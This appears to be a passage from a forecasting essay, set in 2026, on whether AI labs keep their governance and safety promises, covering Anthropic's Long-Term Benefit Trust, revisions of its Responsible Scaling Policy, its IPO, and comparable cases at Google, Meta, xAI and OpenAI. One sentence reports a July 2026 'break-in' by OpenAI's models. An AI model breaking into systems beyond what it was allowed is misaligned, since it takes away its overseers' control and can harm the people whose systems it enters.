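Outsiders have complained for years that they cannot check what the trust can do. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust on unpublished terms, and that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, by the same critic, found little alarming in the certificate. It suggested that the real power over the trust lay in the unpublished trust agreement, which lets the company and some stockholders go to court to enforce the trust. loops reached a similar view and added that a second unpublished contract, the Voting Agreement, might require the trust to appoint directors in a certain way.

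Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, appeared four days before Anthropic published its prospectus. It described the trust's terms as still undisclosed and said the trust could block important decisions. Working from the certificate, loops found only a right to advance notice of certain actions, which the trust's directors could then try to stop. Two careful accounts disagreed about whether the trust had a veto, which is a good reason to publish the documents.

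The trustees' independence is a separate worry. When Anthropic announced Ben Bernanke's appointment in July 2026, it stressed that trustees hold no equity in the company. That removes the most obvious temptation, but the founders helped pick the first trustees, and those trustees picked the next ones. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thought the founders' involvement could either preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*).

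Turnover has been high. Of the five original trustees, only the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health charity, remained in October 2026. Another, Paul Christiano, is now on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whom Anthropic introduced as a trustee in January 2026, had left by October. The other three trustees at that point were Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, judged that this looked like a good governance body and not an AI safety body. That is a fair criticism of the trustees' backgrounds, but the trust's main task is choosing directors, which may require good judgment of people at least as much as engineering expertise.

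### What each version of the Responsible Scaling Policy changed

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, when investors valued the company at about $4 billion. The policy sorted AI models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modeled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle germs. Models at the time were ASL-2. An ASL-3 model would make catastrophic misuse substantially easier, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon. The policy required Anthropic to put stricter safeguards in place before releasing such a model.

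The policy's boldest feature was that it "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if a model's abilities outran the safeguards, according to the text quoted in *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter essay. The essay also repeats a critic's account that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast", as Ulysses had his crew bind him. The account is second-hand, but it suggests that people relied on the promise when deciding where to work.

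| Version | What Anthropic added | What it dropped or narrowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, Sep 2023 | Safety levels, and a pause if safeguards lag | |
| 2.0, Oct 2024 | Named capability thresholds, each with required safeguards | The promise to define ASL-4 tests before training an ASL-3 model; longest gap between tests rises from three months to six |
| 2.1, Mar 2025 | Further thresholds for weapons and for AI that does AI research | |
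| 2.2, May 2025 | | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0, Feb 2026 | Regular risk reports, a public safety roadmap, outside review in some cases | The commitment to pause on its own |

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy made the ASL-3 security standard easier to meet. Eight days after it took effect, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the ASL-3 safeguards on, although it had not established that the model needed them. The release alone makes Anthropic look as if it went further than its policy required, so a coder should save each version of the policy to catch earlier changes to the standard.

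Version 3.0 went much further. It divided the policy into what Anthropic would do alone and what it thought the whole industry should do, and moved the strictest measures into the second part. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It still promised to delay a model if it judged both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

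The lenient coder calls this "diluted", because a narrower written promise replaced the old one. The strict coder marks the promise "abandoned", because both conditions depend on Anthropic's own opinion, which leaves nothing checkable. The strict reading is better here because an outsider could have tried to check whether the old safeguards were ready, but cannot tell what the company's leaders believe about their lead.

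Anthropic's argument about rivals has merit, but the company could have made the same argument in 2023. One thing that had changed was its hopes. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, which introduced the policy, described the company's hope for a "race to the top" in which other laboratories would adopt the same standard. OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote similar frameworks, but the binding rules that Anthropic wanted for everyone were slow to come. Stopping had also become far more expensive, since investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in the month it dropped the promise, about 95 times its value when it made the promise.

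The trust did not prevent the change, and the rules gave it no power to do so. Changes to the policy need the board's approval after "consultations" with the trust, so the trust is entitled to give its views but has no veto like the one that stopped the sale of the .org registry.

Anthropic has since described a slowdown as something for the industry to do together. Days after filing to go public in June 2026, it suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development, provided that its global peers agreed and someone could enforce the deal (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters*). Mowshowitz similarly read the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow down on its own, though it will accept outside evaluators even if its peers do not.

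### The dispute with the Department of War

In the same week that it gave up the pause, Anthropic refused to drop two limits on the military's use of Claude. Since July 2025 it had held a contract worth up to $200 million with the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The terms barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. The department wanted the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose and gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to agree.

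Amodei publicly refused the day before the deadline. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that a foreign adversary might use for sabotage. Military contractors therefore had reason to avoid Claude too. Anthropic sued, and in March the federal judge Rita Lin blocked the measures, calling them "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation" (quoted in Parallax's anonymous essay *The Trust*). In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation, and in June CNBC was still reporting "ongoing tensions" (Slashdot's *Anthropic Files to Go Public*).

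The coder marks the promise as kept and counts from February 2026, because the contract was not public before the dispute. Parallax concluded more broadly that Anthropic's unconditional promises have survived while its conditional one failed. That fits the facts so far, but it rests on two or three promises, and the difference may lie in how much Anthropic stood to lose by keeping them. The contract was small for a company that had just raised $30 billion, while pausing would have meant falling behind in its whole business.

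Keeping the promise may even have benefited Anthropic. Claude's app rose to the top of Apple's American download chart that weekend, and recruits who cared about the issue had a new reason to apply. But Anthropic kept the promise under real pressure, because the supply-chain label threatened far more than $200 million and nobody at the company could have known that a judge would step in.

The limits are also narrower than they may sound. Anthropic never promised to avoid military work, and Amodei objected to fully autonomous weapons largely on the grounds that today's models are too unreliable for them. If Anthropic later decides its models are reliable enough, it can drop that limit and claim, with some justification, that it has been consistent.

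Anthropic's promise to keep Claude free of advertisements has had no comparable test. The company made it in February 2026, just as OpenAI was introducing advertisements, and said it would explain its reasons if it ever needed to revisit the decision, a qualification WhatsApp's founders did not attach to their promise.

### What changed when Anthropic went public

Anthropic sold about $81 billion of stock to the public and $26 billion privately to seven technology companies, at $83 a share. Including the extra shares its banks could sell, it expects to keep about $117 billion after costs, Zinner reported. The seven companies were Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. Five of them already sold Anthropic chips or computing capacity. Their new shares carry no vote on general matters, and neither do the stakes of Amazon and Google, which came to 14.6%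 and 13.4% of the company.

The proceeds comfortably cover the $70.7 billion of contracts that fall due in the year to September 2027. But they cover only about 13% of the roughly $900 billion that Anthropic has committed to spend over a longer period, nearly all of it on computing power, and the company has to earn or raise the rest. A low need for outside capital is the feature associated with keeping a founding mission that Anthropic most clearly lacks.

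Public shareholders cannot easily use that dependence to change the board. The seven founders jointly hold a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the general vote and decides the three board seats that the trust does not fill. Wise (2026) noted in *Anthropic IPO Live* that any four founders can direct the share. If most of them cannot agree, its votes generally follow the split among the ordinary voting shares, according to Lichtenberg.

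The trust elects the other four directors, but filling one of those seats requires additional approval. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trust as an independent body that helps to balance profit against the mission. The approval requirement matters because the trust has a majority of only one. If a dispute kept the fourth seat empty, the board would again be split three to three.

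The listing also changed who can get rid of the trust. Fried and Reiter wanted investors to have that power, but outside shareholders now hold at most 49.9% of the general vote, so they cannot form any supermajority of it without the founders. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if employees vote with them. Employees other than the founders receive Class E stock, which votes only on limited matters that Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* describes as "specified protections".

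This turns an investors' safeguard into an insiders' one. Founders and employees chose to work on the mission, which may make them better judges of it than a pension fund. They also own a great deal of stock. Each co-founder has about 240 million ordinary shares, worth

240 million × $88.91 = $21 billion

at the closing price on 20 November. Each has pledged to give away 80%, which would still leave about $4 billion. The trustees have no such stake, but the people who can overrule them do.

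The founders' share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained members of their company for 90 days. The board would then split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which slows a hostile takeover (KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report). According to the same report, directors would still have to follow the provisions on Anthropic's public benefit even if someone outside the trust gained control of the Class T share. But that purpose is so broad that it probably wouldn't constrain a new owner much.

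None of these rules specifies who can stop the release of a dangerous model. According to Popular AI, the prospectus says the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement to defer to the board on such a release. The board has a safety and risk committee. In October its members were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, both chosen by the trust. OpenAI's agreement with California, by comparison, names a committee that can halt a release. Anthropic's trust can replace directors who make a bad decision, but it might not be able to do so before the model is released.

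The trustees now also notify the board's nominating committee before appointing their successors, which gives the committee a chance to influence the choice but not to veto it. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister, sits on that committee. Nasdaq permits her membership because the trust's power makes Anthropic a "controlled company".

Anthropic gave something up in two other steps around its listing. It put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund, worth about $75 billion at the same closing price. Bilanz reported that Anthropic may use the fund for gifts to charities or to support its mission in other ways, so a coder should wait to see where the money goes before treating it as a donation. The company also published a *Public Benefit Report* (2026) and promised a new one every year, while Delaware requires only a statement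 to stockholders every two years. The report measures progress towards five goals, including one that "the technical problems of AI safety are solved", and closes with comments from the trust. The goals are too broad to code, but anyone can check whether the next report appears.

### Google's weapons pledge and DeepMind's bid for independence

When Google bought the London laboratory DeepMind in January 2014, DeepMind's founders reportedly insisted on an ethics board to oversee how Google used their technology. Google never disclosed who sat on it. DeepMind's leaders then spent years negotiating for a legal structure that would give them more independence, at one point proposing one used by nonprofit groups. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks, and that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would oversee DeepMind's work.

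Neither episode belongs in the table, because nobody published the terms and a coder therefore cannot date a breach. They are still evidence about structure. DeepMind's founders had asked for a guardian after selling the whole company, so the guardian had only the power that the buyer was willing to give it. Ben & Jerry's got a much better contract from Unilever, but that also failed eventually.

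DeepMind made one public promise that a coder can use. In 2016, while working with British hospitals on a health app, it said patients' data would never be linked with Google accounts, products or services. In 2019 its health team and the hospital contracts moved to Google. The strict coder marks the promise as broken because the app had become a Google product. The lenient coder points out that the hospitals still controlled the data and that Google kept it separate from its other services.

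Employee protests led to Google's weapons pledge. In 2018 thousands of employees objected to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used Google's AI to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract, and in June its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published AI principles listing applications that the company would not pursue, including weapons and "surveillance violating internationally accepted norms". Google also tried outside oversight, announcing an advisory council in March 2019, but ended it nine days later after staff protested about its membership.

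On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list and instead promised human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Demis Hassabis, who leads DeepMind, and his colleague James Manyika explained the change by saying that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead it. The strict coder records "abandoned" because Google no longer rules out any use by name. The lenient coder notes that the old list's clause on international law survives in altered form.

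Some critics would date the breach earlier, to Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract with Israel's government that Google and Amazon won in 2021. Google said the contract was not aimed at military or intelligence work. Without evidence of a specific forbidden use under the contract, the deletion is the safer date for the breach.

Google faced no ultimatum like the one Anthropic received. It had no trustees to consult, and Brin and Page, who could outvote all other shareholders, let the change happen. The employees whose protests had produced the pledge in 2018 had much less influence by 2025, after repeated layoffs and the firing of about 50 staff over protests against Nimbus.

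### Meta's open models

Meta let people download its Llama models and run them on their own computers. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg published an essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, which Meta introduced by saying it was committed to openly accessible AI. Zuckerberg argued that openness was in Meta's interest because the company did not make its money by selling access to models. By the standard used earlier, the promise looked safe, since Meta's revenue did not depend on breaking it.

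Meta's commitment to open source was looser than it sounded. Llama's licence required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission and forbade some uses, so many programmers denied that it was open source. Zuckerberg had also said in an interview that Meta would stop open-sourcing its models if one became too dangerous to release. In July 2025 he wrote that Meta would need to be careful about what it chose to open source. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from its new superintelligence laboratory, without publishing the weights, the numbers users need to run a model themselves. It said it hoped to open-source later versions.

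The strict coder records "abandoned" because a hope is not a commitment. The lenient coder can point to the older Llama models, which Meta cannot take back from people who have downloaded them. As with Redis, earlier users kept what they had and lost only later releases on the same terms. Meta's change is also a reason not to rely on self-interest to keep a promise, because a company can change its mind about its interests in less than two years. Once Meta was spending tens of billions of dollars on new models, giving them to competitors looked less attractive.

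### xAI's legal status and its merger into SpaceX

Musk set up xAI in Nevada in March 2023 as a benefit corporation, the state's version of a PBC. CNBC reported in August 2025 that the company had dropped that status by May 2024 without announcing it. At the time, Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its public purpose, and one of his lawyers still described xAI as a benefit corporation in a May 2025 court filing.

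The table leaves out xAI because the purpose in its incorporation papers, a general positive effect on society and the environment, was one that no coder could check and few users can have known about. xAI still gave up its public benefit corporation status after about 14 months, the fastest known exit among the large AI companies. The Delaware vote on Allbirds was public, but a private company with a dominant founder can make the same change with hardly anyone noticing.

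The table includes xAI's small but precise promise to publish a safety framework. In May 2024, xAI signed the commitments made at a government summit in Seoul, which included publishing such a framework. It released a draft in February 2025 and said a revised version would follow within three months, but it did not publish the framework until August. The strict coder marks the promise as broken because xAI missed the May deadline, and records the later publication in a separate field.

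xAI merged with Musk's social network X in March 2025, and SpaceX, his rocket company, took it over in February 2026. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) already treated SpaceX as one of Anthropic's main competitors. Anyone who wants to hold xAI to an early promise now has to find out whether SpaceX inherited it. Mergers of this kind are a reason to record the company that made each promise separately from the company that can break it.

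### Scoring companies on their White House commitments

The four records above come from searches for notable promises, which biases the selection. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* avoided that problem by starting from a fixed list, the eight voluntary commitments that the Biden administration secured from 15 companies in 2023. Apple joined in 2024. The commitments covered testing models before release, sharing information about risks, protecting model weights from theft, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, marking AI-generated content, public reporting, research on risks to society, and work on society's greatest challenges.

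Wang and her three co-authors turned phrases from these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. They scored 16 companies on each indicator, making 480 judgements in all. They collected each company's own documents up to the end of 2024 and used an AI search tool to find more, which they checked by hand. A company scored 1 on an indicator if the documents showed that it had done what the phrase required, and 0 otherwise.

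The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The top six companies, each with at least 60%, were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers that includes Anthropic, Google and Meta. xAI was not among the signatories.

The commitment to protect model weights, which was judged on three indicators, had the lowest average score, at 17%. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero, so the other five, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, together received about eight positive judgements out of a possible 15, or 53%.

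A low score does not prove that a company failed to keep a commitment. Most of the commitments did not require disclosure, and the researchers used no leaks, press reports or outside analysis. A company with excellent security that it did not discuss would score zero on security. Some commitments also suited some companies badly. Several signatories mostly did not develop their own models, and Meta published the weights of its main models, though it still had unreleased ones to protect.

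High scores also need careful interpretation. OpenAI scored best of the 16 companies, yet the strict coder found that it had broken five of its six main promises, one of them during the period the study covers. Both results can be true because the White House commitments mostly asked for activities that a responsible company could do at modest cost, such as testing models and reporting on them, while the promises OpenAI broke would have limited its fundraising, its ownership or its use of scarce computing power. The researchers also could not say how many of the activities the companies would have done without signing anything.

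The study stops at the end of 2024, so its scores do not reflect later events. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish its safety documentation until weeks later, and that August 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaching the Seoul commitments. Google disagreed. In December 2025, a panel of experts convened by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, graded companies on a broader set of safety practices. It gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D. These grades depend on the panel's judgement and reward good practice whether or not a company promised it, so they cannot replace a record of promises. They place Meta much further behind Anthropic and OpenAI than its top-six position in the White House study would suggest.

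## Making a forecast about an AI lab, step by step

Scores and grades describe what a lab has done so far. To estimate whether it will keep a commitment until a given date, a forecaster combines that record with the base rates from other companies. She can do this in seven steps:

1. Write a question that two strangers would settle the same way, with a date and a source.
2. Choose the reference class.
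3. Find its yearly hazard rate.
4. Convert that rate to the length of the forecast.
5. Adjust the odds for features that set this company apart from the class.
6. Allow for the chance that the class is the wrong one.
7. Write down what would change the answer.

Suppose that companies in the class broke a certain kind of promise at 10.6% a year, which comes to 20% over two years. The odds of a break are then 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. An outsider with nothing to gain can block the change at this company, and the forecaster gives that a ratio of 0.5. The company also needs a lot of investors' money, which gets a ratio of 2.5. The result is

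0.25 × 0.5 × 2.5 = 0.31, and 0.31 ÷ 1.31 = 24%.

These are the odds of a break, so a ratio above 1 makes a break more likely. The likelihood ratios for foundations were for keeping a promise, so she has to invert them here. For the sixth step, suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that a different class, in which 60% of companies broke the promise, is the better comparison. Her forecast becomes 0.8 × 24% + 0.2 × 60%, or 31%. In this example, her doubt about the class changed the forecast more than the two features did together.

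### How AI companies differ from the comparison cases

AI labs need far more money than the companies in the comparison groups did, which should make them more likely to break their promises. Over two years the effect may be small at Anthropic. Mowshowitz calculated that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it in October 2026. The listing then raised more than enough to pay the contracts due in the next year. Some of that money replaced financing Anthropic could already request, since Google's $10 billion purchase cut the amount still available from Google from $20 billion to $10 billion, according to Zinner. A lab with enough cash to pay more than a year's bills can refuse an investor's demand. Anthropic's longer-term commitments are far larger, so it may not be able to refuse in 2030, and longer forecasts should give more weight to the need for capital.

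Labs also face pressure events much more often. WhatsApp was sold once in the 13 years before it introduced advertisements. In 2026 alone, Anthropic had a $30 billion funding round, an ultimatum from the Defense Department and a stock market listing. Its value rose from about $4 billion in 2023 to the $1.5 trillion that Reuters expected before the listing, as KSL reported. If a promise has a 90% chance of surviving each such event, its chance of surviving three in a year is 0.9³, or 73%. A yearly rate of broken promises taken from slower companies will therefore be too low for a lab's promises about conduct.

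Staff can push a company toward its mission or away from it. They won Google's weapons pledge, but they also reversed Altman's dismissal at OpenAI. At Anthropic they have a formal role. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch article, explains that the board's nominating committee can reject the trust's choice for one "designated" seat, or the trust's removal of that director without cause. Employees then vote on the matter. Most of them own stock, so they may prefer a director who favours growth, but many joined for the mission. A ratio near 1 is therefore the safest choice.

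Government pressure has so far helped preserve AI labs' protective structures but worked against their limits on government use. State attorneys general made OpenAI keep its nonprofit in control, while the Defense Department tried to make Anthropic drop its limits on military use. A forecaster should lower the odds that a protective structure will end if officials can object to the change, and raise the odds that a limit on government use will weaken.

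Unlike an ice cream maker or a messaging service, an AI lab might cause a catastrophe. The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's models brought new promises and closer scrutiny, which probably protects existing structures for a while. But each new promise is another one the company can break, and after a much worse incident a government might replace the company's rules with its own.

### Will Anthropic's trust still elect a board majority?

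This question looks simple, but in late October 2026 its answer depended on the wording.

| Wording | Answer |
|---|---|
| The charter lets the trust elect most of the authorised seats | Yes, four of seven |
| Directors chosen by the trust fill most of the occupied seats | No, three of six |
| The trust can fill a majority of seats without anyone else's approval | No, only three of seven |

The answer to the second version would have changed from yes to no when Jay Kreps resigned in May, although nobody had changed the trust's rights. The answer to the third was already no when Anthropic listed. The first version is best for a forecast because it matches the wording of Anthropic's prospectus, in which the trust's directors make up a majority of the "authorized members" of the board.

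The full question is whether, on 31 December 2028, Anthropic's certificate of incorporation will give the Long-Term Benefit Trust the right to elect a majority of the authorised board seats. The source is the latest certificate on file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. A listed company normally has to report a charter amendment within days, so any change would soon be public. If another company has absorbed Anthropic by then, the answer is no.

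The closest class consists of companies with outside investors in which guardians held a formal power that the investors could not simply vote away. Ben & Jerry's guardians had theirs for about 25 years, until the owner rewrote the bylaws in December 2025. OpenAI's nonprofit has controlled the for-profit business for nearly eight years. That is one loss in 33 years, or 3.0% a year, with a 95% interval from 0.1% to 17%. Over two years it gives

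1 − 0.97² = 5.9%, or odds of 0.063.

Unlike at Ben & Jerry's, the people with the most votes at Anthropic set up the trust themselves. Lichtenberg noted that the co-founders would keep their 50.1% of the votes even if they gave away 98% of their shares, so their pledges to charity will not give outsiders control. Investors also have little financial reason to fight such arrangements. Lichtenberg cited Jay Ritter's finding that technology companies with unequal voting shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years. Since the founders have also just sold stock on these terms, a ratio of 0.5 seems fair.

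A ratio of 1.5 covers the ways in which insiders could end the trust's power, such as founders and employees joining to overrule the trustees. Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that the trust's share will one day disappear, in order to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change", a phrase from its filing that KSL reported. Both ratios are judgments, since no set of cases is large enough to measure them. They give odds of

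0.063 × 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.047, or 4.5%.

The second class is the 14 public promises, which companies broke at about 6% a year, or 12% over two years. There is a one in five chance that this class is the better comparison, so the forecast is a 6% chance that the trust loses its right (0.8 × 4.5% + 0.2 × 12%) and a 94% chance that it keeps it. The next table changes one part of the calculation at a time.

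| Change | Chance that the trust loses its majority |
|---|---|
| None | 6% |
| Add Reuters, whose special share dates from 1984 | 4% |
| Leave out both ratios | 7% |
| Raise the second ratio from 1.5 to 3 | 9% |
| Give the two classes equal weight | 8% |
| Use the top of the interval, 17% a year | 23% |
| Forecast ten years ahead, without the 0.5 ratio | 37% |

The forecaster's judgments about Anthropic's features barely change a two-year forecast. The yearly rate and the length of the forecast matter a great deal, and the rate is estimated from a single loss. She should spend her next hour looking for more companies with guardians instead of refining the ratios.

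The question would still resolve as yes if insiders used the trust's separate agreement to choose friendlier trustees, because the certificate would stay the same. Before the listing, that agreement was the only possible way around the trustees because, according to loops, converting the trust's share into an ordinary one needed the trust's consent. A second question on whether the trustees still elect their own successors would cover this case.

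### Will OpenAI's Foundation still be the only one to appoint directors?

The question is whether, on 31 December 2028, OpenAI's certificate of incorporation will still give the Foundation the sole power to appoint the company's directors. Delaware keeps the certificate on file, and OpenAI will have to publish it if the company goes public. The question covers only appointment because two-thirds of the shareholders can already remove a director. An investor's right to suggest a candidate would not count as a loss of the Foundation's power, as long as the Foundation makes the appointment.

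The class is the same, so the odds start at 0.063. The attorneys general could object to any change, which earns a ratio of 0.5. Against that, OpenAI announced a plan to end nonprofit control in 2024, and a listing may be close. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, reported that the chief executives of Nubank and the bank BNY had joined OpenAI's boards ahead of a possible listing in 2027. A ratio of 3 for these two facts gives odds of 0.094, or 8.6%. For the second class, OpenAI's own record of 18% a year comes to 33% over two years. The weighted forecast is

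0.8 × 8.6% + 0.2 × 33% = 13%.

This estimate is probably too high because it counts the 2024 plan twice. The plan is the main reason for the ratio of 3, and it led to three of the five breaks in the second class. A good check is to work out the steps by which the change would happen and multiply their probabilities. Jesse Fried told Fortune (2026) that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to list at a reasonable valuation, he would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement. He added that Sam Altman "seems to be quite effective at getting what he wants."

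Suppose there is an 85% chance that OpenAI tries to list by the end of 2028, a 20% chance that it then asks to share the power of appointment, and a 25% chance that the attorneys general agree. The product is

0.85 × 0.20 × 0.25 = 4%.

Adding 2% for other routes, such as a merger or a court order, brings the total to 6%. Calculations like this tend to come out too low because people forget routes and assume that each step is harder than it is. For example, OpenAI would be more likely to ask if it expected a yes. Averaging the two methods gives about 10%, so the Foundation has about a 90% chance of keeping its sole power.

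The prospectus will be the best new evidence. If it leaves the Foundation's shares as they are and the listing succeeds, the main reason to ask for a change will be gone, and a forecaster could cut the chance of a loss to about 4%. If OpenAI postpones the listing and blames its structure, an estimate of 20% would be reasonable.

### Will Anthropic weaken its safety policy?

The third question, about conduct, is whether Anthropic will publish, by 31 December 2028, a version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that drops or narrows a commitment in the version in force on 5 December 2026. Two coders independently compare saved copies of both versions, and a third decides if they disagree.

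The usual hazard formula suits a promise that a company can break only once. Anthropic can weaken a long policy again and again, so the better formula uses the average number of weakenings a year:

chance of at least one = 1 − e^(−rate × years).

Three of the four revisions up to February 2026 dropped or narrowed something. That makes three weakenings in 2.4 years, but the period ends on the day of the third, which inflates the rate. The standard correction is to leave out the last event, which gives 2 ÷ 2.4, or 0.83 a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one weakening in two years is 81%, or odds of 4.3 to 1.

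Version 3.0 had already moved the strictest measures to a list for the whole industry, so fewer demanding commitments are left to drop. Applying a ratio of 0.6 for this lowers the chance to 72%. The second reference class is the nine AI company promises, with a rate of 39% a year, or 63% over two years. Including it brings the estimate to 70%.

California's safety law could make this forecast more or less likely to come true. Its penalties make breaking a published commitment more expensive, but they also give a company's lawyers a reason to narrow the wording in advance, so effective penalties could themselves lead to the forecast outcome.

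A 70% chance sounds like a harsh verdict on Anthropic, but much of it comes from the breadth of the question. Suppose the policy contains 30 separate commitments and each has only a 4% chance of weakening in two years. If they are independent, the chance that at least one weakens is

1 − 0.96³⁰ = 71%.

The estimate would be much lower for one named commitment, such as the promise of regular risk reports. The 14 promises suggest 12% over two years and OpenAI's record suggests 33%, so about 20% is a fair estimate. Comparisons between labs should therefore use commitments of the same size. Otherwise, a lab with a two-page policy will look more faithful than one with a fifty-page policy simply because it promised less.

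If three of four revisions at Anthropic weakened something, the corrected estimate for the next one is (3 + 1) ÷ (4 + 2), or 67%. OpenAI is a useful comparison because it has already announced a revision of its Preparedness Framework. That revision follows a serious incident and is under scrutiny from a state prosecutor, so it will probably strengthen more provisions than it drops. The question would still resolve as yes if OpenAI dropped a single provision, so a forecaster who wants to know whether the policy became safer overall would need a separate question.

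### Forecasting structure and conduct separately

Anthropic's policies can change while the trust keeps all its rights, because the trust influences them indirectly. According to Popular AI, the trust chooses most directors, the board supervises the managers, and managers and staff decide how to build and release Claude. Each group can use its own judgment. Trustees who believe Anthropic has to stay at the frontier might also approve of a weaker policy, and so might trustees who care deeply about safety.

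The two forecasts can be combined into one table. If the trust lost its majority, the chance of a weaker policy would be higher, perhaps 90%. With a 6% chance of the first and a 70% chance of the second overall, the four outcomes for the end of 2028 are:

| | Policy weakened | Policy not weakened |
|---|---|---|
| Trust keeps its right | 65% | 29% |
| Trust loses its right | 5% | 1% |

By far the most likely outcome is that the trust survives and the policy gets weaker, much as OpenAI kept its nonprofit in control in 2025 but removed its profit caps. Reporters will probably pay more attention to the loss of a trust than to a paragraph deleted from the policy, so someone who follows the news could easily conclude that nothing had changed.

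The separation also affects how to use new evidence. If the fourth seat on Anthropic's trust stays empty for another year, the chance that the trust keeps its legal right hardly changes. But the board could then split three to three, which should raise the forecast probability of a weaker policy by a few percentage points.

### The auditor deadline and other near-term tests

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have a much closer deadline. They signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. On 3 December they agreed with his AI task force on dates for four of its central goals, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). By 31 December each company must set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an external auditor to do the same. *Trump's AI Task Force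 Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) points out that there is no penalty for missing the date. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies also set January dates for control standards and board reviews.

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, wrote in *Anthropic's IPO puts AI accountability to the test* (2026) that Anthropic's mission "needs machinery". An auditor could be a useful part of that machinery, depending on what its contract allows it to see and publish.

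The forecaster needs to define what counts as hiring an auditor. OpenAI already has four organisations assessing its safety on site, and it might say that one of them is its auditor. A company could also hire an auditor without naming it. A workable question is whether, by 15 January 2027, the company or the White House will have stated publicly that the company had engaged an outside auditor for model safety by the deadline.

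Comparable cases are mixed. OpenAI appointed its second nonprofit-only director six weeks early, but xAI, now part of SpaceX, published its safety framework about three months after its own deadline. Hiring an auditor is cheap for companies this rich, and the White House is watching, so 80% is a reasonable estimate for each. If the six outcomes were independent, the chance that all of them succeed would be

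0.8⁶ = 26%.

The companies' outcomes are not independent, because the task force could extend the deadline for everyone or press everyone to meet it. If the companies always succeeded or failed together, the chance that all six meet the deadline would be 80%. About 50% is a fair compromise, and the expected number of companies that meet it is roughly five.

Meeting the deadline should barely change the longer forecasts. Suppose 95% of labs that will keep their costly safety commitments hire an auditor on time, and so do 85% of labs that will weaken them. Hiring one on time then multiplies the odds of a weaker policy by 85 ÷ 95, which lowers the forecast for Anthropic from 70% to 68%. Missing the deadline is three times as common in the second group (15% against 5%), so it would raise the forecast to 88%. The later deadlines, when companies have to set standards and let their boards review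 the results, should be more informative because meeting them could delay a release.

Several other events would also change the forecasts:

- OpenAI's first public report on its mission would show whether the Foundation has staff of its own for oversight.
- A proposal in Anthropic's first proxy statement, the document that sets out what shareholders will vote on, could give early warning of a change to the trust.
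- A ruling in California's suit against OpenAI could add a court to the list of outsiders who can object.
- The next version of either lab's safety policy would settle a question about conduct on the day it appears.

### Markets and expert opinion

Prediction markets let people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 10 cents suggests a chance of about 10%. Mowshowitz reported that Anthropic's value in such markets fell by about 4% in response to its third-quarter revenue figures. The company's value could rise whether or not the trust survives, so this fall cannot be used to check any of these three forecasts.

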